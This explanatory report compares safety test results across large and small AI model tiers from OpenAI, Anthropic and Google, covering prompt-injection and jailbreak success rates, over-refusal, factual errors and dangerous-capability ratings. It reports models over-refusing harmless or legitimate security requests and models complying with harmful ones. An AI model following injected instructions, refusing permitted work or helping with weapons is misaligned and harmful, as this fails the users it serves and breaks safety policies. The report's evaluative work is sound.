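OpenAI's older prompt-injection test, which hides instructions in data from connected services, had become too easy, with Sol and Terra scoring 1.000 and Luna 0.999. A harder version uses stronger attacks on web search and on function calling, in which the model runs outside programs and reads their output. OpenAI reported scores on it of 0.910 for Sol, 0.946 for Terra and 0.897 for Luna.

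Subtracting each score from 1 gives the failure rate, the share of attacks that an agent running on the model would follow. This is 9.0% for Sol, 5.4% for Terra and 10.3% for Luna. Luna fails almost twice as often as Terra, even though their scores are close. Terra also fails 40% less often than Sol, the flagship.

In August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The models' ranking changes with the attacks used, so a model's size doesn't reliably predict its resistance to prompt injection.

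### Jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 is much stricter than StrongReject. Automated attackers adapt over a conversation and get a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all n. A model that withstood each attack 95% of the time would survive 20 independent attacks only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). OpenAI wrote that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. It did not discuss Terra or Luna.

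The GPT-6 results are more informative about the effect of model size. OpenAI used a fixed set of attacks generated by models it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-6's training, to check that the new models could also resist unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted without its external filters.

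| Subject of the attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Hacking | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Among the GPT-6 models, resistance to attacks falls with each step down in size, except that Luna does better than Sol on hacking. In the severe biology category, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Luna, or 15 times as often. The same attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison favours GPT-6 because the attackers had practised on older models.

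The safety gap between Astra and Luna appears mostly in adversarial tests. In OpenAI's ordinary refusal test, Astra gave safe answers to 99.8% of severe biology requests and Luna to 98.5%. Luna's better scores may also overstate how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI warned that some of them may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, and Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 2.2% for Astra.

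### Claude Haiku 4.5 beside Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with the larger Sonnet 4.5 on many of the same tests in October 2025. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, harmless answers | 99.38% | 99.29% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Malicious coding requests, safety score | 100% | 98.7% |
| Malicious requests in Claude Code, refused | 69.39% | 66.94% |
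| The same, with added safety instructions | 99.17% | 95.51% |
| Injection while using a computer, attacks stopped | 72.2% | 78.0% |
| The same, with outside filters | 92.4% | 82.6% |
| Injection through email, chat and documents, attacks stopped | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Injection through command-line tools, attacks stopped | 93.4% | 96.0% |

The difference on ordinary harmful requests is within the margin of error, but Anthropic found a weakness in scientific subjects, including biological and radiological weapons. When asked how to make the smallpox virus, Haiku 4.5 gave many warnings and then a theoretical outline, whereas its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, refused. Anthropic judged the outline far too vague to be harmful, but said it was working on more consistent refusals.

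Haiku 4.5 did clearly better than Haiku 3.5 in longer conversations. Anthropic tested the models in exchanges of up to 15 turns on subjects such as romance scams and violent extremism. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any.

The coding results depend on the instructions the models receive. Without extra instructions, Haiku and Sonnet each complied with nearly a third of the 49 malicious requests in Claude Code. After Anthropic changed the instructions that Claude Code gives the model, Haiku refused almost all of the malicious requests. It also became more cautious about legitimate security work, allowing 87.71% of those requests, while Sonnet allowed all of them. A company that builds its own coding tool on Haiku would have to write similar instructions to get similar results.

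During computer use without filters, prompt injection attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time against Haiku and 22.0% against Sonnet. With filters, the rates fell to 7.6% and 17.4%, making Haiku the more resistant of the two. OpenAI's scores without filters help compare what two models have learned, but they may not show which product is safer.

### Factual errors

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly on questions about people, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to make more things up. The next table adds nano to OpenAI's SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 card and shows how often each model was wrong when it answered. The last two columns assume that a model declined every question it got neither right nor wrong.

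| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Mini and nano gave fewer wrong answers in total than the flagship, but they were less reliable when they did answer, and nano was wrong about three times in four. Mini might therefore suit someone who wants as few false statements as possible, but the flagship is the better choice for someone who needs to trust a given answer.

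These factual-error percentages are less certain than they appear. Every SimpleQA question has a known answer, but for ordinary conversations OpenAI relies on a grading model that looks up each claim on the web. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

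OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on conversations in which users had reported a mistake, and again found that larger models tended to make fewer errors. Smaller models also scored lower on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical questions from clinicians, where Sol got 60.5 out of 100, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7. Luna still beat the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, which got 51.8. In the next generation, OpenAI reported 60.8 for both of the lower tiers, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and 64.7 for Astra.

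Haiku 4.5's system card has no test of general factual accuracy. The nearest equivalent is a bias test in which some questions come with all the information needed to answer them. Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 got 71.2% of those right, compared with 82.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 90.7% for Opus 4.1. It also scored lower than the model it replaced, Haiku 3.5, which got 76.7%.

### Which scores fall with size

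Factual accuracy falls most consistently from larger to smaller tiers. Scores for refusing plainly harmful requests show no steady decline except on gore, because refusing takes little knowledge and developers can train any tier to do it. Prompt-injection scores don't follow a consistent order by tier either.

o4-mini and o3 scored nearly the same on jailbreak tests, but both models almost always passed, so the tests could show little difference between them. The smaller model was clearly easier to jailbreak under the harder attacks used to test GPT-6 and in the earlier Gray Swan contest. A developer that reports only plain requests or easy jailbreaks can therefore make a less safe small model look as safe as its flagship.

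## Google's reported safety declines in Gemini Flash

In spring 2025 Google reported a safety regression in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its new small model. The model broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash had, by 4.1 percentage points on a test with written prompts and by 9.6 points on a test with images. The general release version in June was worse, at 8.7 and 12.9 points above 2.0 Flash. Later Flash models mostly improved on their predecessors, but in September 2026 Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 points worse than its predecessor in languages other than English. Google's model cards give these changes from earlier models but not the violation rates, so readers can't tell how often any Flash model fails the tests.

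### The 2025 results

Both sets of figures appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), which Google updated on June 26. The table shows each version's change from 2.0 Flash. In the first three rows a plus sign means more violations, and in the last two it means an improvement.

| Test | What it measures | Preview, April 2025 | General release, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Violations in answers to written prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
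| Image-to-text safety | Violations in written answers to prompts with an image | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Multilingual safety | Violations across several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Tone | How the model's refusals sound | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | Doing what the user asks while staying safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

A violation is an answer that breaks Google's content policies. These cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google grades the answers automatically, as OpenAI does in its tests.

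The preview beat 2.0 Flash on three of the five measures, including a small drop in multilingual violations. By June, multilingual violations were instead 1.55 points higher than 2.0 Flash's, so the released model did worse on all three tests that count violations. The other two measures, tone and instruction following, mainly concern how pleasant and useful the model is. The tone test is meant to catch the "preachy" refusals that Google's models tended to give. Part of the 33.5-point gain in instruction following could come from safer answers, but Google does not separate those from answers that are only more obliging.

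Google's technical report on the whole family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), was more positive. It says the 2.5 models "maintain robust Safety metrics" compared with earlier generations, but that sentence does not mention the decline in Flash.

### Percentage points or relative change

Google described its figures as "an absolute percentage increase or decrease", which is an awkward phrase, because a change in a percentage can mean two things. If the old model's violation rate is v₁ and the new model's is v₂, then:

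change in percentage points = v₂ − v₁

relative change = (v₂ − v₁) ÷ v₁

Google has not published 2.0 Flash's violation rate, so take 2% of answers as a hypothetical figure. A rise of 4.1 percentage points would bring the rate to 6.1%, or 410 more violations in 10,000 answers. A relative rise of 4.1% would bring it to only 2.08%, or about eight more.

The evidence strongly favours reading the 2025 figures as percentage points rather than relative changes. That is what "absolute" normally means here, and Google's later cards are explicit. The July 2026 card for Gemini 3.6 Flash has "percentage point" in the heading of its results column, and the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a month later, labels the figures "pp". Both cards still introduce the results with the 2025 wording about an absolute percentage, so the 2025 figures could be relative only if Google had since changed what that wording means.

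If the figures are percentage points, they also set a minimum for the undisclosed rates, because a rate must be at least as large as its increase. The general release of 2.5 Flash would then have broken Google's policies on at least 8.7% of the written test prompts and at least 12.9% of those with images, according to the automatic grader. Ordinary users would presumably see far fewer violations, because few of them make the kinds of requests used in safety tests.

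### What a reader cannot learn from a change

The most important missing number is 2.0 Flash's failure rate on the text test, because Google's figure of +8.7 gives only the change in percentage points between that model and the June version of 2.5 Flash. If 2.0 Flash failed 2% of the test, 2.5 Flash failed 10.7%, more than five times as often, which would be a sharp break with a good record. A starting rate of 40% would put 2.5 Flash at 48.7%, only about a fifth higher, and would mean that both models were poor.

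Google also does not report the number of prompts, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error. For a hypothetical rise from 2% to 6.1%, testing each model on 100 prompts would give a margin of about 5.4 percentage points either way, so the whole rise could be chance. With 1,000 prompts per model, the margin would be about 1.7 points, and the rise would almost certainly be real. Google DeepMind wrote that it expects its automated results to vary, but did not say by how much.

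A single figure for all six policies can also hide opposing changes. If a model became much worse on harassment and much better on medical advice, the total might hardly change. GPT-5.6's decline on gore was visible because OpenAI reported a separate score for each category.

A customer also can't use these figures to choose between Flash and the flagship, Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported fewer violations on all three tests, with drops of 8.6 points for text and 2.8 for images. However, Google compared Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was two generations old, and Flash with the previous Flash.

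Google did not report 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro side by side, which would have settled which was safer, but their results can be linked through Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), which also used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the baseline. In that card, 2.0 Flash scored 1.0 point lower than 1.5 Pro on text violations and 1.5 points higher on image violations. Adding the June results places 2.5 Flash 7.7 points above 1.5 Pro on text, and therefore 16.3 points above the 2.5 Pro preview. The same calculation for images places 2.5 Flash 17.2 points above the preview. These would be very large differences between two models in one family. But Google changed its tests between the cards and warned that results from different cards are not directly comparable, so these figures are only weak evidence that Flash was less safe than Pro.

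### Google's explanation

Google DeepMind gave two reasons for the decline. It had trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely, which made the models more willing to take on requests that earlier models had wrongly refused, and its automatic grader makes mistakes. Staff who read the flagged answers found that they were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or violations that were not egregious. The real violations mostly came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction.

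This account is plausible. A novelist who asks for a bigoted speech by a character in the 1930s may well get a better scene from 2.5 Flash, and a strict grader may count that scene as hate speech. The account also has some independent support from within Google. A team separate from the model's developers ran its own tests, on prompts the developers never saw, and found that 2.5 Flash performed similarly to 2.0 Flash on content safety, including child safety.

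Google did not say how many of the flagged answers were false positives, which are errors by the grader, and how many were mild violations, which are errors by the model. The grader presumably also made mistakes about 2.0 Flash, so false positives could explain the rise only if the grader was wrong more often about 2.5 Flash. That could happen if the newer model gave full answers where the old one refused, but Google published no evidence of this. The separate team's finding also came without numbers.

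Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released in July 2025, also weaken the first reason. Its instruction following improved about as much as Flash's: 29.7 points with reasoning turned off and 32.0 with it on, compared with 33.5 for Flash. Yet Google DeepMind reported that text violations rose by only 1.2 points without reasoning and 3.7 with it, and that image violations fell. So a model could become much better at following instructions without producing more image violations. Flash's 12.9-point rise in image violations needs further explanation, perhaps the kind of images in the test or the mix of training data.

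### The critics and the outside tests

Kyle Wiggers's TechCrunch article *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety* brought the preview's results to wider notice in May 2025. It came out before the general release, so people usually cite the smaller pair of figures, 4.1 and 9.6. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which works on AI policy, told TechCrunch that there is a trade-off between following instructions and following policies, because some users ask for things the policies forbid. He acknowledged that Google had described the violations as not severe, but objected that it had published too little about the particular cases for independent analysts to judge whether there was a problem.

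That objection still holds for the June version, which added a second column of changes but no examples or counts. Google could have answered it with a half-page table showing the number of flagged answers in each policy area, divided into false positives, mild violations and serious ones. Such a table would not have helped an attacker. Google had already faced similar complaints about its flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that an AI governance expert had called that model's card "meager".

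TechCrunch also pointed to an outside benchmark, SpeechMap, which measures how models respond to sensitive and controversial prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far less likely than 2.0 Flash to refuse them. In TechCrunch's own testing, 2.5 Flash readily wrote essays in favour of replacing human judges with AI and of widespread warrantless government surveillance.

These tests support Google's statement that the new model was more willing to engage. They are weak evidence of a safety problem, because an essay in favour of surveillance does not obviously break any of the six policies, and many people would say a writing tool should produce one on request. A direct test of the decline would have to give both models the same forbidden requests and grade the answers against Google's rules.

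### Later Flash and Flash-Lite models

Google has reported results from the three violation tests for each new Flash and Flash-Lite model since then, most recently in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). As of late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's documents, lists no newer general-purpose Flash model, although there are later cards for separate audio and Omni models.

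The table gives changes in percentage points. Lower is better for the three violation tests and for unjustified refusals, and higher is better for tone and instruction following. A dash means Google did not report that measure for the model. The date is that of the card.

| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Instruction following | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
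| 2.0 Flash (April 2025) | 1.5 Pro 002 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | No change | – |
| 2.5 Flash, preview (April 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | +10.1 | +30.1 | – |
| 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 | +33.5 | – |
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | – | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | – | +0.8 |
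| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | – | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | – | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | – | +1.1 |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning off (July 2025) | 2.0 Flash-Lite | +1.2 | +1.7 | −0.4 | +6.2 | +29.7 | – |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on (July 2025) | 2.0 Flash-Lite | +3.7 | +1.1 | −5.6 | +9.9 | +32.0 | – |
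| 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | +14.59 | – | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +3.04 | – | +5.32 |

After June 2025, the only rise close to those in 2.5 Flash was the multilingual result for 3.8 Flash. Text violations fell in four of the next five Flash models and in both of the newer Flash-Lite models.

The Flash-Lite results show that reporting a change in violations without the underlying rate can mislead. In July 2025, image safety looked like the strong point of 2.5 Flash-Lite because it was the only violation test on which the model beat its predecessor. Eight months later, Google DeepMind reported that image violations were 21.7 percentage points lower in 3.1 Flash-Lite, so 2.5 Flash-Lite must have failed at least 21.7% of the prompts in the test Google was using by then. Google may have made the test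 harder in the meantime, but customers who had chosen the older model for work with images had no way to know that its violation rate was so high on any version of the test.

On text safety, too, Google revealed weaknesses in each previous model only once it had a better one to sell. In March, it said 3.1 Flash-Lite outperformed the previous model on both safety and tone, with text violations down 1.18 points. In July, Google DeepMind reported a further drop of 8.14 points for 3.5 Flash-Lite, which means the March model had failed at least 8.14% of the later test.

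### Where the series breaks

Adding up the changes in a column may not reliably show whether Flash recovered from its 2025 decline. From 2.0 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the changes for text add up to +1.1 points, which would mean an almost complete recovery. The changes for images add up to +10.6 points, which would mean that most of the decline remains.

The image total is almost certainly wrong. Google reported exactly no change on images for 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. If these models were failing a tenth of the test, five in a row would be unlikely to match their predecessors to the decimal place. More likely, the old and new models all had a failure rate of zero, either because Google has fixed the problem or because the test has become too easy to reveal one. Google reported only the change and not the rate itself, so readers have to guess whether the rate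 was zero.

The text total is unreliable too, because Google revises its graders and prompts between cards.

The baselines also change. The 2.0 Flash results are relative to a larger tier, Gemini 1.5 Pro, while every later Flash result is relative to another Flash model. A model's name can also cover several snapshots. Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* announced new versions of 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the company updated their cards on September 26, 2025. The 2025 figures in the table are for the earlier versions. When Google DeepMind compared 3 Flash with "Gemini 2.5 Flash" that December, it did not specify whether it meant the June or September version. The comparison for 3.1 Flash-Lite also omits the older model's version and whether its reasoning was turned on. That setting matters because, in the July 2025 results, reasoning made 2.5 Flash-Lite 2.5 points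 worse on text and 5.2 points better on images.

In December 2025 Google replaced the instruction-following test with a test of unjustified refusals, which uses borderline prompts that a model should answer. This makes the table easier to interpret, because a needless refusal is more clearly a fault than a low instruction-following score. But nobody can now check whether the large gains in instruction following, which Google had used to explain the safety decline, continued in later models.

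The tone results are the least clear. Until August 2026 the test measured the tone of the model's refusals. For 3.8 Flash, Google describes it as measuring the tone of the model's responses, which is much broader. The footnotes to the 3.7 and 3.8 results also give Gemini 3 Flash as the baseline for tone, although the column headings give 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. The footnotes may be left over from an earlier card, but if they are right, the small changes in tone are relative to a model from the previous December.

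### Safety against refusals

The later results allow a better test of the trade-off that Woodside described and that Google relied on in 2025. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fits it well, as text violations fell by 8.14 points while unjustified refusals rose by 5.32. Google DeepMind called the rise in refusals a slight regression and said the model was more likely to refuse on sensitive topics in order to stay safe. Google gave up some helpfulness to reduce violations, the opposite of what happened in 2025.

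Other models avoided the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Gemini 3 Flash had 3.1 points fewer text violations than 2.5 Flash and 10.4 points fewer unjustified refusals. The improvement in 3.1 Flash-Lite was greater on both measures when images are included. These models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than their predecessors did, which lets a developer reduce both errors at once. It seems that 2.5 Flash became less safe partly because of how Google trained it, and that making a model more helpful did not require making it less safe. This argument is limited because 2.5 Flash may have left more room for improvement than a better model would have.

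From 3.5 Flash onwards, each new Flash and Flash-Lite model has refused slightly more borderline prompts than the one before. The four increases for Flash add up to about 3 points, though adding figures from different model cards is unreliable. Google describes the level of refusals as low each time but doesn't give a rate, so a user who finds the newest model more reluctant knows only the direction of the change.

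### The multilingual decline in 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the clearest case of a regression since 2025. Its multilingual violations rose by 5.4 percentage points from 3.7 Flash, more than the 4.1-point rise in text violations that made the news the year before. Google DeepMind acknowledged that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", but whether the change was slight depends on the starting rate. If 3.7 Flash failed 1% of the test, 3.8 Flash failed 6.4%, which many people would call a serious decline. The rise reversed nearly all of the 5.45-point drop in multilingual violations that Google DeepMind had reported for 3.6 Flash in July.

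Google explained the declines in 3.8 Flash less fully than those in 2.5 Flash, for which the 2025 card described the kinds of request behind the extra violations. For 3.8 Flash, Google repeats a general statement it has used since December 2025, that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Its human testers found similar or better content safety than in 3.7 Flash, but Google does not say which languages they worked in. If most of them tested in English, their finding would not conflict with the automated result or offer much reassurance about it.

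The model is available in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chat-style version of Google Search, so the decline could affect a great many people. Google does not name the languages in the test or report results for each one. The 5.4-point rise could be spread evenly across languages, or it could come from much worse results in two or three languages and no change in the rest. A company with customers who write in Hindi or Portuguese would have to run its own tests before moving from 3.7 Flash to 3.8.

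## Dangerous-capability ratings for small tiers

A model that handles everyday harmful requests well may still know enough to help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. Developers rate that risk separately, as a dangerous capability. Small tiers have been rated above, below and level with larger models. In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini higher than the larger o1 for autonomy. That October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under a lower safety level than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in July 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna the same High ratings as the larger Sol. Google DeepMind has used tests of its Pro models to rate Flash and Flash-Lite, and OpenAI does something similar for the top level of its scale. The evidence supports this method better for hacking than for biology.

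### How developers reach a rating

A developer first describes, in words, a threshold for one kind of severe harm. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help cause a disaster, so the developer chooses proxy tests, which are safer tasks that need some of the same skills. It sets a pass mark for each test, often based on human experts' scores. Staff then weigh the results and choose a level, which determines the protections the model needs before release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

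The table puts the main thresholds in plain words. Anthropic's is the one it used for Haiku 4.5.

| Developer | Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat |
| OpenAI | Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help |
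| OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic | Threshold for ASL-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
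| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Create a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections |

For example, OpenAI based three pass marks in its biology tests on experts' scores. On a set of virology questions, 36 specialists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the score that put a specialist in the top fifth. It set the other two in the same way, from groups of 19 and 12 scientists, so all three pass marks are rough guides based on small samples.

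The next table compares the best GPT-5.6 score on each test with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Refusals count as correct answers in Terra's 84.1% but not in Astra's scores.

| Biology test | Pass mark | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | 55.8% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Published laboratory methods | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | 41.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
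| Practical know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) | 63.3% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | 48.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

GPT-5.6 passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the whole family as High. OpenAI said that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with human participants might still change the rating. On the published figures, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol each passed only two tests, though Sol missed a third by 0.8 points. OpenAI still rated both models High, so it does not base the rating on the pass marks alone.

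OpenAI has used a stricter counting rule for the Critical level in biology. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to the system card, OpenAI skipped one of three tests because the model had already fallen short on the other two, and a majority was enough to decide the rating.

Expert opinion can also raise a rating. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its newest work. GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models had all stayed at High. A developer that waits for proof may release a dangerous model without adequate protection, so it makes sense to raise the rating once the lower one is in doubt.

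### o3-mini, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6

Size alone doesn't predict how a small tier's rating will compare with that of a larger model:

| Small tier | Its rating | Larger model | Larger model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Medium for model autonomy | o1 | Low for model autonomy |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | High in biology and cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol | High in biology and cybersecurity |

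OpenAI rated o3-mini under an earlier version of its framework, which had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The model was rated Medium for persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, which covers the ability to work without supervision and to contribute to building better AI. OpenAI attributed the autonomy rating to stronger coding and research engineering. o3-mini still did poorly on realistic machine-learning research, a capability required for a High rating.

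OpenAI could release o3-mini despite its Medium rating because the old rules allowed it to deploy any model rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings from the framework and replaced the model autonomy category with AI self-improvement. o3-mini's rating therefore has no exact equivalent today, but it shows that a new small model can overtake an older, larger one at a skill that matters for safety.

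Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of protections that the company chooses according to what a model can do. Under ASL-2, the basic set, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and guards its parameters against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds filters aimed specifically at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against skilled thieves. Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed these protections.

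Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 because its tests indicated that the model posed only limited risks in the production of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 stayed under the stricter ASL-3. Tests of Haiku itself are better evidence of its risks than a comparison of model sizes would be.

ASL-2, the lower level, doesn't require the weapons filters, so more depends on Haiku's own refusals. Haiku's vague answer about smallpox therefore matters more than the same answer from Sonnet would.

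With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a High rating to smaller members of a family for the first time. The reason seems to be that each generation of small models improves while the thresholds stay roughly the same. At hacking, the small tiers were only one or two versions behind the flagship. On OpenAI's set of 63 hacking puzzles, Luna beat GPT-5.4, a large model that OpenAI had already rated High. Terra beat GPT-5.5, and Sol beat them all with 96.7%. The order was similar on ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, where Luna was close to GPT-5.4 and Terra to GPT-5.5.

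Models with the same rating can differ widely in ability. The version of Luna that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August passed the hacking puzzles but failed OpenAI's other test for High, which uses real flaws in web applications. It also succeeded in 61.5% of simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 83.3% for Sol. OpenAI kept both models at High. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for AI self-improvement.

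### How Google rates Flash

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for risks including weapons, hacking and AI research. It also sets an alert threshold below each level to give early warning that a model is approaching it. Google uses its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro to apply the framework to Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

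Neither Pro model reached a critical level, but both reached the alert threshold for hacking. Inferring Flash's rating from Pro's therefore leaves less room for error in hacking than in areas where Pro stayed below that threshold. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came out five months after 3.1 Pro, which gave a small model some time to catch up. Flash-Lite is Google's cheapest kind of model and may well still be much weaker than Pro, but a few direct scores would show whether it is.

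### The case for inheriting Sol's result

OpenAI's test for Critical hacking ability takes a lot of computing power. The model spends days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software and tries to turn them into working attacks. OpenAI ran this test only on Sol, which found promising flaws but did not produce a complete attack. OpenAI then applied the result to Terra and Luna because they are "smaller and less capable on proxy evals". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

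1. Sol did not reach Critical in the long search for flaws.
2. Terra and Luna score lower than Sol on easier hacking tests.
3. A model that scores lower on the easier tests will not do better in the long search.
4. Therefore, Terra and Luna have not reached Critical either.

OpenAI gives evidence for the first two premises and assumes the third. If all three are true, the conclusion follows, and OpenAI avoids a lot of computing to test models that probably wouldn't reach the level. The argument applies only when the flagship hasn't reached a level. If it has, its result doesn't show whether the smaller tiers have too, so OpenAI has to test them or compare them with some other model.

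### Does capability rise with tier?

In hacking, it mostly does. OpenAI ran the same tests on three GPT-6 models in September 2026:

| Hacking test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: progress towards attacks on known browser flaws | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| The same kind of test with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws in browser software | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
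| Sandbox Bench: targets breached, out of 22 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Luna never scored higher than Sol, nor Sol higher than Astra. OpenAI warned that the models' ExploitBench scores may be too high because their training data may have included the older flaws. The test with recent flaws largely avoids that problem, and Luna solved none of it.

The August results for simulated networks also support the premise. Sol and Luna both attempted 12 of the 13 scenarios, with 16 tries at each, and one success counted as a pass. Sol passed ten and Luna seven, and Luna passed none that Sol had failed. However, Sol failed one scenario that both GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.3 Codex had passed. A model that is stronger overall can still do worse than a weaker one on a particular task, so testing the specific skill is more informative than a general ranking.

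Biology provides the best-known exception. On the 60-question test of practical know-how, Terra scored 84.1%, the highest of the GPT-5.6 family and above Sol. At first sight this contradicts the idea that capability rises with tier. But the test is short, so the score has a wide margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.841 × 0.159 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.093

That is about nine percentage points either way, or roughly 75% to 93%. This range includes the 80% pass mark, so the test can't show with confidence that Terra is above it, let alone that Terra has more of the tested knowledge than Sol. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.5 had scored higher than any of the new models, and suggested noise and an overly easy test as explanations.

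The same thing happened in August, when Luna came first on this test with 82.97%. Sol also passed the 80% mark, so it trailed by less than three points, or fewer than two questions. The August result is weak additional evidence because the test used the same 60 questions, and any that happen to suit the smaller models would have helped them both times.

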